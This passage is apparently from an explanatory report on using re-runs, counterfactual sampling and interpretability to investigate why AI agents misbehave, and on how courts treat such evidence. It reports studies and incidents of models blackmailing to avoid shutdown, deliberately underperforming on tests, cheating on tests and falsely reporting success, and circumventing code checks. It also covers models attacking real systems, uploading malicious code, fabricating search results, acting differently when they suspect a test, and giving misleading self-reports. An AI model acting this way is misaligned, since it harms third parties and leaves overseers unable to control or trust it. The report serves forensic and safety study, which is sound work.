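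Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of CHIVE's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. With 30 answers per version, chance alone would almost never produce a 50-point change. The 15-point limit is less reliable, because an edit that really reduced a rate from 60 to 35 percent would still show a change of 15 points or less about a fifth of the time.

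They also had a judge model, which was not shown the results, flag the kind of faulty edit described above, where several things change at once. This removed about 10 percent of the cases. They removed roughly another 10 percent because the effect did not recur when a second agent made the same edit in its own words.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these results to test whether looking inside a model helps explain its behaviour. They gave a predictor (usually Claude Opus 4.8) a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One such tool, an activation oracle, answers questions about these numbers. Another, a natural-language autoencoder, describes them in words, and a third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks them into labelled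 features.

The table shows how well each predictor did on Gemma. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that the predictor rated every edit that worked above every edit that did not.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
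| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In the Twitch case, it described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers. The real xQc is a famous streamer, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting was irrelevant.

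The test mostly covers simple behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, and the tools could only read activations, not change them. Anthropic also uses such tools for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues still conclude that causal claims from these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". When an investigator can run the edited input, that gives better evidence.

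### DoVer's edits to failed agent runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to complete agent runs. It used Magentic-One for three sets of tasks and AG2 for a fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the model for every agent. In Magentic-One, an agent called the orchestrator makes plans and gives instructions to other agents that browse the web or read files. DoVer first divides a failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan. For each trial, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the run up to the edited step and lets it continue, three times per edit.

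Ma and colleagues called a guess validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and partially validated if there was clear progress without success. They called it refuted if the agents followed the edited instruction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. They called the remaining cases inconclusive.

| Source of tasks | Edited trials | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
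|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

A refuted guess can be as useful as a validated one. In one task, the agents had to find a particular train's arrival time. The language model guessed that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so DoVer told the agent to open that file. The agent did so, but the runs still failed. It had already opened the file in the original run.

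More than half of the guesses in the first three rows were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. For example, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

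The success rates are harder to interpret, because the main experiments do not include runs that resume from the same step without an edit. Some failures disappear on a second attempt anyway. Luan and colleagues repaired 6.9 percent of their failed runs with plain restarts. The problem could be larger for the mathematics tasks. The agents had failed only 214 of 2,400 at first, so some of those failures may have been bad luck, and much of the 49 percent success rate may come from the second attempt. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, and neither repaired any of 26 failed GAIA runs. But those methods started from the end of the run, so the comparison does not show how many runs would have succeeded if resumed from the middle without an edit.

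Later methods add the controls that earlier ones lacked. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), ReplayRCA compares each re-run that changes an action with a matched re-run that keeps the original action. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT adds a correction to a recorded conversation and also tests harmless messages and corrections at the wrong step.

Even a properly controlled repair may not identify the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits any diagnosis that leads to an effective change, and acknowledges that the diagnosis need not identify the earliest cause of the failure. If the investigator added "refund exactly 90 dollars" to the refund agent's input, the overpayments would probably stop, whatever had caused them. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failed run, which is one reason they doubt that every failure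 has a single responsible step.

### How often the agent errs and whether it would have erred this time

The refund policy experiment shows that clearer wording lowers the rate of overpayment, but not whether it would have prevented this particular overpayment. The agent still overpays in 24 percent of runs with the clearer policy, so it might have overpaid in the original run even with that wording.

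The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats interventions and counterfactuals as two levels of causal question. An intervention changes something and produces new outcomes, each with its own random draws. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different and the random draws had stayed the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to language models.

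Engineers call any re-run with a deliberate change a counterfactual re-run, but in Pearl's terms almost all of these are interventions, including those in CHIVE and DoVer. An intervention is enough for a shop to decide whether to rewrite its policy, but whether the vague policy caused one particular customer's refund is a counterfactual question.

### Keeping the randomness the same

To answer the counterfactual question, an investigator needs a rule for how the original random draws would have played out with different probabilities. The Gumbel form of sampling, which adds random noise to each option and picks the largest total, supplies one. Written with probabilities instead of scores, the rule is

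choice = the option i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

The noise gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has exactly the shape needed for each option to win with probability pᵢ. The counterfactual keeps the noise and changes only the probabilities. Suppose for now that the whole refund decision is a single choice between 900 and 90 dollars. Two draws that both produced the overpayment can then lead to different answers:

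| | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for 900 and for 90 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 0.1 |
| Totals with the original policy (60% and 40%) | −0.21 and −0.42 | 1.49 and −0.82 |
| Refund | 900 dollars | 900 dollars |
| Totals with the clearer policy (24% and 76%) | −1.13 and 0.23 | 0.57 and −0.17 |
| Refund | 90 dollars | 900 dollars |

The clearer policy would have prevented the error in the first draw but not in the second, where the noise strongly favoured 900.

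In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) reuse the noise from the original run. Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of space, so they store the random-number generator's state at each position and recreate the noise when they need it. Restarting the generator from the same seed is not enough when the model resumes partway through a text, because the generator would supply noise that belonged to earlier tokens.

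They tried this on a short story about a Captain Lyra, changing the name in the first sentence to Maeve. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original within a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for much longer but still ended differently. In a larger test on answers to 2,000 questions, text generated with the original noise was also closer to the original answers than text generated with fresh noise.

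Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for text whose noise was not saved. At each position, it randomly draws noise that would have made the original model choose the recorded token, then uses that noise to generate text from a changed model. Many noise values fit the same record, so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible texts. In one experiment, they used a model edited with other researchers' technique to place the Louvre in Rome. Of the texts that had originally mentioned the Louvre and Paris, 54.6 percent now put the museum in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. The edit also had side effects, such as moving the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 in one example.

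Both methods need the score of every token at every position, so a customer of a closed model cannot use them.

### What the two error rates allow

When the agent makes a single choice between two amounts, the calculation with Gumbel noise is simple. The clearer policy makes 900 less likely, so every draw of the noise that produces an overpayment with the clearer policy also produces one with the original. Of 100 possible draws, 60 lead to an overpayment with the original policy, and 24 of those still do with the clearer one. The edit would have prevented the other 36, so the chance that it would have prevented this error is 36/60, or 60 percent.

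Another assumption is that the original draw tells us nothing about what would have happened with the clearer policy. The chance of prevention is then just the rate of correct refunds with the clearer policy, 76 percent. The same experiment fits both assumptions, and others too:

| Of 100 possible draws | Overpays with both policies | Only with the original | Only with the clearer | With neither | Chance that the edit would have prevented the error |
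|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 24 | 36 | 0 | 40 | 36/60 = 60% |
| Independent noise | 14.4 | 45.6 | 9.6 | 30.4 | 45.6/60 = 76% |
| No overlap | 0 | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60/60 = 100% |

In every row, the first two numbers add up to 60 and the first and third add up to 24, as the experiment requires. No arrangement that meets both conditions gives less than 60 percent. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general limits of this kind in 2000 for what they call the probability of necessity, the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its suspected cause. If p₀ is the error rate with the original input and p₁ the rate with the edited one, the limits are

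(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₁) / p₀

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. For 60 and 24 percent, they are 60 and 100 percent.

More re-runs would estimate the ends of this range more precisely, but they cannot narrow it. Each re-run uses either the original policy or the clearer one, so it doesn't show what the same draw would have produced with the other. Even a million re-runs, which would measure the two rates almost perfectly, would not show how much the two groups of overpayments overlap. With 50 re-runs per version, the lower limit of 60 percent is an estimate, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 31 to 77 percent.

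The range narrows to exactly 60 percent if we assume that the clearer policy never causes an overpayment the original would have avoided. Ordinary re-runs cannot test that assumption, though it seems plausible. The range is also narrow when an edit is very effective. In CHIVE's `randomNum` case, where the error fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, the same formula gives 96 to 100 percent.

A team that ran its own model and saved the state of its random number generator would not have to assume a kind of noise, because it could put the original random numbers through the decoder it actually used. That would give a definite counterfactual for that decoder, but the result could depend on an arbitrary detail such as the order of the options. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this happens if the decoder lays the probabilities end to end.

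Suppose the agent can also pass the case to a human. An edit lowers the probability of paying 90 dollars from 30 to 5 percent and of paying 900 dollars from 60 to 24 percent, and raises the probability of passing the case to a human from 10 to 71 percent. If the options are listed in that order, "900" occupies the stretch from 0.30 to 0.90 before the edit and from 0.05 to 0.29 after it. The two stretches do not overlap, so the edit would have prevented every overpayment. If "900" came first in the list, with the same probabilities, its stretch would shrink from 0–0.60 to 0–0.24, and the edit would have prevented only 60 percent of the overpayments.

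Gumbel noise avoids this dependence on order. It also has counterfactual stability, meaning the choice switches to another option only if that option has become more likely relative to the original choice. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise share this property and that it may not suit every application.

All these calculations treat the refund as one choice, but the model may write a thousand tokens of reasoning before the amount, each with its own noise. A clearer policy could change an early word, and the saved noise would then apply to different sentences. The limits of 60 and 100 percent still hold because they depend only on how often the whole process ends in an overpayment, but the Gumbel figure of 60 percent no longer applies. To replace it, an investigator would need the model's weights and the recorded reasoning, and would have to generate the rest of the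 run many times with noise that fits the record.

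## What re-running can show about an agent's reasons

Re-running the agent with a reworded refund policy can show that vague wording makes it more likely to overpay. Someone who asks why the agent overpaid may also want to know which step in its reasoning led to the payment, or what it was trying to achieve, and each of these questions needs a different kind of experiment.

| Question | In the refund case | Experiment |
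|---|---|---|
| Which inputs made the action likely? | Does a clearer policy lower the rate of overpayment? | Edit an input and re-run the agent |
| Which written reasoning steps led to it? | Did the sentence "each chair costs 900 dollars" lead to the payment? | Regenerate the reasoning without that idea |
| What aim was the agent pursuing? | Was it trying to apply the policy, or to please the customer? | Find situations where the two aims predict different actions |

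Re-running an agent with a changed input can show that the change affects its behavior without showing why. A clearer policy should reduce overpayments whether the agent had misread the vague policy or used its vagueness as an excuse to please the customer, so a drop doesn't show which happened.

### Which inputs made the action likely

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied an agent built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The agent's task was to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that the company's main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The agent added a warning about this to the email in 65 percent of runs. The researchers then edited the files and instructions and counted the warnings again.

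| Edit | Runs in which the agent warned the investors |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The company moves from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| The review says that the business is lawful | 56% |
| The review says that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The instructions no longer mention an automated workflow | 51% |
| The product monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Several edits combined | About 3% |
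| Routine material replaces everything troubling | 0% |

Removing the ethical problem had the largest effect of these single edits, but more than half of the warnings remained. The agent evidently had several sufficient reasons to warn investors, and some hid the effect of others. After the team removed several reasons, moving the company to Sweden lowered the warning rate only from 18 to 13 percent. The review also included a note that the company had described its client misleadingly to investors. When the team also removed that note, the same move lowered the rate from 19 to 3 percent.

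The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a design that can help separate such causes. It varies 12 features of a test environment independently, runs agents on many combinations, and estimates how much each feature changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour.

Edits can also distinguish between two explanations of the same action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model might not have realised that the company was real, or it might have assumed it had permission.

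Anthropic restarted the model from the recorded run and varied the clues it saw. When the run was left unedited, the model interacted with the company's system in about 69 percent of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67 percent). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Missing information about permission therefore mattered much more than missing information about whether the company was real.

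### Which written steps led to it

A model's reasoning may contain a sentence that looks like a motive, but the model might have acted the same way without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a well-known blackmail scenario. The model plays an email assistant that an invented company plans to wipe at five o'clock. It reads that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

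The team used four reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, two Qwen models and a version of Llama. For each model, it collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations from each sentence in those traces. Another model sorted the continuations into six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

Deleting a sentence once is a weak test, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. The stricter measure works as follows:

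1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Keep continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning.
3. If the old idea returns later, regenerate from that point until it stays away.
4. Compare the outcomes with those that occur when the original sentence is present.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another:

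effect = Σₐ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence present, and p(a) is its probability when the idea is absent from the whole continuation. The effect is zero if removing the idea does not change these probabilities. In the refund case, suppose the agent overpays 95 percent of the time after writing "each chair costs 900 dollars", and 40 percent of the time when that idea never appears. The effect is about 1.1. If the rate fell only from 95 to 94 percent, the effect would be about 0.001.

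Sentences about self-preservation scored between about 0.001 and 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove and stayed out after one to four rounds of regeneration. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had larger effects. On the simpler measure, which lets a removed idea return, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

These results are good evidence that the sentences about survival did little to produce the blackmail, at least in this scenario. They are weaker evidence about the threat of shutdown itself, because the emails about the wipe are still in the model's input even when it writes nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a "null finding" and do not treat it as definitive, because the model's internal computation may differ from what it writes.

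In the same scenario, an instruction in the prompt can greatly affect how often a model resorts to blackmail. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to continue pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed a similar instruction, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent.

### Sentences written by an investigator

As a shortcut, an investigator could type a new sentence into the recorded reasoning, such as "wait, I should check the price of one chair". Macar and colleagues found that even if the agent still refunds 900 dollars, it is unsafe to infer that such a check would not have helped.

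They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. They wrote some by hand and took others from a different model or from another run of the same model. Most had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. They then had the model continue from the same point many times, and picked continuations in which it expressed the intended idea on its own. The sentences the model produced this way had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

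This is probably because a borrowed sentence fits badly with the text around it, so the model ignores it or soon writes something that overrides it. Handwritten sentences left the next lines of reasoning unaffected in 24.5 percent of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4 percent for the model's own sentences.

Handwritten text can also have a strong effect, however. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model attacked another organisation's systems and stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted the model at that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. It stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that the environment was simulated.

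A large effect like this shows that the model responds to the idea, but it doesn't show that the model would have written the sentence itself. A small effect may only mean that the sentence was a poor fit. In the refund case, the investigator should look for re-runs in which the agent checks the price unprompted, and see how much it refunds. To do this, the investigator needs readable reasoning, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not give their customers.

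### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Readable reasoning can still mislead. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes how models leave out factors that shape their answers, and how the steps they do write can differ from the computation that produces the answer.

Macar and colleagues traced how a factor can influence a model's answer when its reasoning doesn't mention that factor. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one reasoning trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint.

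The researchers then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the trace. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted reasoning.

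In the refund case, a customer's angry tone might have a similar effect. The agent's reasoning could discuss only the order and the policy, while the tone made each step slightly more generous. Someone searching the reasoning for a false sentence would find none, but could still discover the cause by editing the customer's message and re-running the agent.

### What the agent was aiming at

An agent's aim is harder to establish because nobody can edit it directly. The harm alone does not show what the aim was. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a system whose aims match its user's can cause harm by accident, while one with bad aims may cause none. Researchers in model forensics, who investigate why a model took a worrying action, therefore try to distinguish an agent that knew it was acting against the user's wishes from one that made a mistake.

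In one case from Singh and colleagues, a model took a mathematics test after reading that if it scored above 50 percent, developers would remove its abilities instead of releasing it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5 percent of runs. Its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, though the behavior looks like self-preservation. When the team clarified in the documents that the warning was not an instruction, R1's rate fell to 4.2 percent, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 percent to zero.

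These edits also made the warning less prominent, so they could have weakened a self-preservation motive too. R1's reasoning was confused, which makes a mistake the more likely explanation. The evidence for o3 is weaker because the team could not read its full reasoning.

The team also added a sentence saying that the test should measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9 percent of runs. Its reasoning addressed the sentence and then argued for disregarding it. From the rates alone, an investigator might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

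Singh and colleagues changed the recipient of the funding email but kept the troubling files the same. The agent disclosed the problem in 88 percent of emails to the company's board and 65 percent of those to investors, but only 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. The researchers infer that the agent was mainly protecting people who might make a bad financial decision. The agent may instead have been judging what belonged in each kind of email, since surveillance is an odd thing to discuss with a landlord.

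### A case of avoided work

*Model Incrimination*, a related conference paper, applies a two-step method to six cases. Investigators first read the agent's reasoning to collect possible explanations for its behavior. They then test each explanation by changing the environment and checking whether the agent behaves as the explanation predicts. Nobody can look up the agent's true motive, so the paper relies on agreement between separate experiments.

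In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic check for a certain kind of programming error, then save the change. The new check blocked the save because the existing code already contained many such errors. The model could fix them all or break its instructions by working around the check. It chose a workaround in 13 percent of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

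| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids work | Fewer errors to fix lead to fewer workarounds | Workarounds fell steadily with the number of errors |
| The model misunderstands the task | Asked what somebody else should do, it sometimes advises leaving the errors | It never did |
| The model knows the user would object and hides its shortcut | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss the shortcut | It did not |

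The evidence therefore suggests that the model was avoiding work, but not that it was hiding anything. The first result is the strongest because it confirms a specific prediction. The last is weaker because a model with something to hide might have produced the same result if it recognised the review as a test, failed to see which option would expose it, or was unwilling to go as far as a cover-up. *Model Incrimination* accepts that such problems limit confidence in this part of the evidence.

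The researchers built the environments for all these experiments and can run them as often as they like. Investigators of an incident in ordinary use may not have such an environment. The researchers acknowledge that investigators need to be able to replicate an incident, and that this is "far from given". They need at least the saved messages and files, and may have to simulate any live services.

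### One action can fit many motives

No number of re-runs can identify the motive behind a single action, because several motives can produce the same action. An agent that overpays by 810 dollars could have misread the order, wanted to please the customer or wanted to close the case quickly.

However, different motives often predict different behaviour in other situations. An agent that misreads orders should also undercharge or overcharge when no customer is complaining. An agent that wants to please should overpay more after an angry message than after a neutral one. Each test can rule out some explanations, and the remaining ones become more credible if they predict results that would otherwise be surprising.

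Re-running an agent can test only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the right one may be unfamiliar. Anthropic once inserted false, defamatory stories about itself into Claude Opus 4.5's search results. The model made up other results instead of reporting the stories, which looked like deception. A closer investigation found that it had treated the stories as an attack meant to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks. Someone who tested only for loyalty to Anthropic could have missed this explanation.

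### Re-runs that look like tests

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a re-run as a test. For example, the shop's test account might use the name "Test Customer", and the agent might be freer with money it takes to be fake.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt its hacking incidents in simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning described at least part of the situation as fake. Since it was fake, these rates may be weak evidence of what the models would do to a real company.

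Awareness of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate evaluation in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, or the models may have recognised the evaluation.

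Restoring a real run reduces the problem, because the model reads the original messages and tool responses. Investigators can also measure how much the remaining clues matter. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model settled on this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45 percent of re-runs with or without the added signs.

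Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the model from uploading the program by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of re-runs.

Some investigators compare runs where the model's output mentions a test with runs where it does not. In the funding-email case, the model behaved almost identically in both groups. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because signs of a test can affect a model's behavior even when its output does not mention them.

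### Asking the agent afterwards

The shop could also ask the agent why it refunded 900 dollars. The harness would add the question to the end of the recorded run, and the model would generate a new answer from the record and the question. The model processes the earlier text again, so it may have much of the same information, but its answer won't necessarily draw on whatever led to the refund.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent that walked into a wall three times while moving through a grid. When questioned separately, the model correctly answered each time that the wall blocked the way. The paper cautions that such answers may recover information the model did not use when it chose the move.

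Anthropic initially relied too much on its models' own statements. In July 2026, it reported, based on the models' reasoning, that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then, it had shown each tool response from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

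The models' answers also changed with the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13 percent of answers when asked normally, and in 27 percent when told that the operators would not read its reply. When Anthropic asked why the model was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases. In 75 percent of answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission for its attack, but when Anthropic asked who had given it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

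Some models describe their own actions accurately. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that included a contradictory test, which they could pass only by cheating. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained it. In one attempt, it wrote code to recognise the exact test question and then reported that all tests had passed. When asked beforehand about 200 hypothetical dilemmas, Kimi never chose a shortcut and Gemini chose one twice.

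Models' general descriptions of their own behaviour are also often wrong. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about how they usually behave. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Their predictions were no more accurate than their answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The models also understated harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves.

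These two studies test general self-knowledge, not explanations of one past action, but they suggest a useful control. The shop could give the refund record to a different model and ask why the agent overpaid. If both models give the same explanation, the original model's answer may be only a plausible reading of the record.

Researchers can still use an agent's explanation to decide what to test. When Singh and colleagues asked the funding-email agent to justify its actions, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics only 84 percent of the time. When they made it rank its reasons, it put human rights first, which is consistent with the effect of the edits. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but its own results are a good reason to check those answers against experiments.

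### Whether human words for motives fit

Calling an agent "lazy" or "deceptive" may claim more than the evidence supports. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies that describe misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. A model may not have one consistent set of beliefs and aims. One part of its computation could produce an action while another represents that action as wrong.

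Human motives do not easily explain one pattern in Anthropic's results. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to act only on systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in the input, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

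Researchers in model forensics try to avoid the problem by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps predict behaviour in many situations. Calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy then means that it takes more shortcuts when a task requires more work. This claim implies nothing about what the model feels, and other researchers can test it on new tasks. If shortcuts were no more common on the longer tasks, the description would be wrong.

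## Using a re-run in an investigation or in court

Suppose the shop discovers a series of overpayments like the one for the chairs and sues the vendor that built its agent. The saved record is evidence of what the agent did. A re-run is a later experiment, so it can only support an inference about the original run. US courts apply different tests to the two.

### The record as evidence of what happened

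Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what they claim. For the output of a system, Rule 901(b)(9) accepts evidence that describes the system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain how the harness logs each tool call and show that the logged refunds match the payment service's records. The shop has to show that the log is an accurate account of what the agent did, but it does not have to show that 900 dollars was the right refund.

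Rule 902 lets a qualified person certify such records in writing instead of testifying. It also covers copies of files, which a checksum can match to the originals. A checksum is especially useful if the shop stored it with a third party on the day of the run, because later edits are then easy to detect.

The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements, may apply to parts of the record. The customer's message is a human statement, so the rule could limit its use as proof that the chair was broken. The rule probably doesn't apply to the agent's tool call. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee that drafts changes to these rules considers the hearsay rule unlikely to apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

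Investigators can also overlook relevant records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases in which Claude had attacked real systems, and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A vendor who says "our logs show no other overpayments" should therefore explain which logs it searched and how.

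### The re-run as an experiment

Courts were judging experiments long before AI, such as an engineer's test of the brakes on a similar car after a crash. If a party offers an experiment to show how an event happened, federal courts generally require conditions "substantially similar" to those of the event. The conditions need not be identical, and smaller differences usually affect only how much weight the experiment deserves. Courts are less strict about an experiment that only demonstrates a general principle.

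A playback in which the harness drops a decimal point shows how the software works, and its result does not depend on the model. A live re-run meant to show how the agent came to choose 900 dollars must match the original conditions much more closely. The vendor's lawyer could object that the model has changed but kept its name, that someone has edited the policy page, or that the test account has a different payment limit. A difference in server load is a weaker objection if the shop reports a rate over many re-runs, because the rounding differences it causes rarely change such a rate by much.

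An investigator who draws conclusions from re-runs will normally testify as an expert under Rule 702. The party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several things for judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed it
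- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

Re-runs with and without an edit do fairly well on testing and error rates, because they produce counts that others can check. They are weaker on standards, because each team chooses its own restart points, edits and ways of classifying results.

An opposing lawyer could also quote Anthropic on the method's limits. Anthropic's edits and simulated tools could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. It also restarted runs partway through, so a model may have behaved badly partly because the input already contained its earlier bad behaviour. Anthropic used language models to classify the outputs and could not check every classification by hand. It therefore has more confidence in differences between versions of an experiment than in any single rate.

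### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI output to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. For example, the vendor might have an office worker restart the agent 20 times and offer the 20 correct refunds as evidence. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence.

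In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. Furman reports that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts. One submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would have to adapt requirements written for human experts to models and algorithms.

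The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice. The rule probably wouldn't cover a log showing a $900 refund, because the log records an event, not an opinion. It might cover the office worker's 20 re-runs if the vendor used them to argue that the agent was sound.

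Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project by November. For now, federal judges have to assess re-runs under the existing rules.

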